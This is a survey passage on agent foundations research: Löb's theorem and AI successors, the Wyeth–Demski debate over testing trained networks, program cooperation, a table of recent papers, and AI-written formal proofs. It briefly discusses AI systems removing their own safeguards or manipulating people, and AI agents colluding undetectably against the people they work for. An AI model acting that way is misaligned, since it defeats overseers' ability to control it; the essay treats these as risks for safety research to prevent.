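A modern AI system consists largely of a neural network with up to trillions of parameters, and nobody can improve it by reading through its parameters and editing a few. Wyeth therefore expects an AI software engineer to train its successor, much as people trained the engineer. It would then face its makers' problem of predicting how a trained network will behave on untested inputs.

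One could object that this is logical uncertainty too, because a network is a program and its output on every input is already fixed. Wyeth answers with the example of a neuroscientist who watches a recording of someone's brain activity and tries to predict their next words. Her best model is too slow to run on all the data in real time, so she feeds a few summary statistics into a faster one. This puts her in practically the same position as if she had cruder sensors. Wyeth argues that our ignorance of what a network will do likewise behaves like ordinary scientific uncertainty, which we can reduce by running tests. We have enough compute to run the network on any particular input, but we don't know which inputs it will be given.

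If people manage to align the first AI engineer that surpasses them, it should be able to align the next one by similar means. Wyeth stresses that this induction has no base case, so it gives no reason to think the first step will succeed. It implies only that trusting a successor isn't a separate problem.

The old problem might come back if a trained system became clever enough to write a seed AI. Wyeth thinks this is no reason to work on the problem now. An aligned system wouldn't rush into building a seed when it could train another successor by a method that had already worked, and we would prefer that a misaligned system not know how to make a seed share its goals.

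The argument succeeds against the obstacle in its original form. Löb's theorem restricts agents that approve an action only after proving that it serves their goal, and no developer holds a large network to that standard. The inductive step is more doubtful, because "similar means" could have a small chance of failing each time. If each generation independently has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its goals, the chance that fifty in a row do so is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. But provability logic doesn't help with error rates, so this gap is no reason to study it.

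Demski's work offers a different reply. Demski and colleagues want assurance that an AI system won't be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people, and a trained network could do either. Demski adds that observations of intelligent agents generalize badly, because an agent can deliberately break a pattern that has held so far. The comparison with the neuroscientist is misleading here because the person in her scanner isn't trying to defeat her model. On this view, tests of a network need an argument connecting them to its later behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to make a good one.

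Wyeth finds Demski's general argument plausible and still considers agent foundations essential, partly because engineering methods haven't made even current models robust. Unlike Demski, Wyeth doubts that a theory of logical uncertainty is the bottleneck, and suspects that the fully general problem is about as hard as the main open questions in complexity theory.

Neither of them is defending provability logic. Demski asks applicants for research fellowships to be able to read and write proofs and to know some probability and expected utility theory. Familiarity with UDT is a bonus, and familiarity with logical induction is a smaller one. The notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* rework Demski and colleagues' third theorem, replacing perfect knowledge with a logical inductor's prices, which again takes the subject further from provability logic's box operator.

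### Whether the theory predicts anything

Critics also complain that agent foundations has produced no predictions testable on real systems. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, grants that the field runs no experiments but argues that it doesn't need them yet. The agents it studies don't exist, and building one as an experiment could be fatal. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only the concepts to understand it. Turing was in a similar position in 1936, when he worked out what machines could compute without building one.

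In a long comment below the essay, a critic rejected both points. The critic argued that researchers have two kinds of partial agent to study, people and current AI models, and that if a theory has no implications for either, we have little reason to trust it about the first really powerful system. The critic added that computation may be a lucky exception, since most informal ideas never turn out to have such a clean definition. Another reader replied that information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity also began with someone thinking hard. The critic answered that scientists accepted such ideas only after checking them against experiments and discarding many others.

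The theorems of provability logic make exact predictions about programs. Anyone who runs two copies of FairBot_k with a large enough limit, and can wait for the search to finish, will see them cooperate. The complaint applies to the idea that trained networks will behave similarly, because there is no test of that idea.

Other parts of agent foundations have begun to connect their theory to trained networks. One researcher predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and reported that they are. Peter Bloem found in 2025 that training a network on a similar task first improves its later predictions of text. Both results favour Solomonoff's theory as a rough model of what networks learn, but neither bears on Löb's theorem.

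A related dispute concerns which puzzles deserve attention. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) recommends puzzles that matter directly for safety, such as how one system could reliably let another correct it. A commenter objected that science advances when researchers pursue the clearest anomalies in current theory, wherever they lead, as physicists did before relativity. Wyeth replied that AI safety is more like landing on the Moon, and does not expect an elegant general theory of agents with limited computing power.

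The five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge illustrate the disagreement between Wyeth and the commenter. The commenter would see them as clues that the standard picture of choice is wrong. By Wyeth's test, they deserve effort only if some safety problem depends on them. However, Wyeth does count Kleene's recursion theorem and logical induction among the reasonably good concepts we have for discussing self-improving agents.

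### Programs that read each other

The best current case for learning provability logic comes from cooperation between AI agents. Levine's 2026 invitation begins its mathematical part with logic and game theory, and Löb's theorem is the first tool it explains, though the survey goes field by field, so the order isn't necessarily a ranking. AI agents are starting to transact with one another. People make their commitments believable with contracts, treaties and audits, but programs could show each other their code.

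Levine sees an opportunity in this, but also a danger that agents that understand each other completely could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could neither match nor detect. A theory of when such cooperation is possible would therefore help someone trying to prevent it.

Research on the subject has picked up since Critch, Dennis and Russell published their list of open problems in 2022. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer described what programs can achieve by simulating each other, and Duclaux and colleagues settled several of the 2022 problems in Lean. Levine also points to work by Oesterheld and Conitzer that defines safe Pareto improvements and gives examples. Suppose several people would each tell an agent to play a game as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' available actions and incentives, made before the game starts, that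 leaves none of the people worse off, even though nobody can predict how the agents will play.

Wyeth's point about successors also applies to opponents. If the other player is a network with a trillion parameters, having its source code doesn't make it feasible to prove that it will cooperate. Provability logic fits better if each network writes a short program to act for it and the two programs play each other. Software agents could plausibly make deals this way, but this is a guess about how people will deploy them. Even then, the programs might use simulation, which requires no knowledge of Löb's theorem.

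### What recent papers use

The table gives a rough idea of where each tool is still used. It covers twelve works from 2025 and 2026 in or near agent foundations, all discussed in earlier sections. It leaves out surveys, drafts of papers already on the list and formalizations of older results. "Computability" includes Kolmogorov complexity and oracles. "Fixed points" means results like Kakutani's theorem. The diagonal lemma counts as logic and the recursion theorem as computability.

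| Work | Subject | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | Cooperation by bounded proof search | Provability |
| Payor | Tiling by proving that proofs will exist | Provability |
| Demski, on Payor and Löb | Comparing two lemmas | Provability |
| Moser and colleagues | Gates for self-improvement | Computability |
| Ebtekar and colleagues | Why learners generalize | Computability |
| Li and Teng | Approximating Solomonoff's predictor | Computability |
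| Mercier and colleagues | Limits of inductive logic | Computability |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Learning to play unknown games | Computability, fixed points |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Agents that predict themselves | Computability, fixed points |
| Kusum | Prediction with reflective oracles | Computability, fixed points |
| Demski and colleagues | Trust and tiling | None of these |
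| Cooper and colleagues | Cooperation by simulation | None of these |

Seven of the twelve use computability, three use provability and two use none of the three tools.

The table is incomplete, and it favours logic and computability because the works were chosen for those subjects. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* topic page lists at least seven posts from 2025 with infra-Bayesianism in the title, and none of them is in the table. A fair sample of the field would probably contain less provability logic. Even in this table, provability logic appears only in work on cooperation and tiling, and two of the three works that use it are short online posts. Computability is much more widespread, so someone unsure which of the two to learn has a reason to start with computability.

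### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write most of a long formal proof, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the power of quantum computers. The system improved its result twice, and Lean verified the final version. Clark adds that people then have to understand what such systems produce.

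Producing derivations is the skill that loses the most value. It was never scarce in the modal part of the subject, because GL is decidable, and it is now becoming less scarce in the arithmetical part.

Somebody still has to judge whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. Such mismatches are common in provability logic. Suppose an AI system presents a Lean proof that some consistent theory containing PA proves its own consistency. The proof may be correct without refuting Gödel's second theorem, because its definitions may use an altered notion of provability to which the theorem doesn't apply, such as one that compares proofs of a sentence with proofs of its negation. A reader who knows the derivability conditions would first check whether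 the definition of the box satisfies them, while a reader who doesn't might conclude that an AI can certify its own reasoning.

Safety guarantees can also be vacuous. "If the system takes this action, nobody gets hurt" is a theorem whenever the system provably never takes the action, just as the agent in the five-and-ten problem can prove that taking $10 would yield nothing.

Choosing definitions matters as much as checking them. Duclaux and colleagues' symmetry argument, for example, depended on how they chose to represent the two actions.

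These skills may not be safe from automation. GPT-5.6 Sol found a flaw in a hypothesis of Critch's bounded theorem, so AI systems can already catch a badly chosen assumption. But they can't settle what a person wanted to express without asking. It is also unclear whether anyone can learn to judge statements without working through some derivations. Many readers who had just followed Yudkowsky's proof of Löb's theorem still couldn't find the faulty step in the argument that 2 = 1.

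Heavier reliance on proof checkers also gives Gödel's second theorem a practical use. When developers replace a checker, they want a proof that the new one is trustworthy. Ordinary program verification can show that its code follows the rules of its logic, but showing that those rules never lead to a contradiction takes assumptions that the logic itself can't prove if it is consistent. John Harrison ran into this limit in 2006 when using the proof assistant HOL Light to verify its own core. Harrison could prove the logic consistent only after either removing the axiom of infinity from the version being verified or adding a stronger axiom to the version used for the proof.
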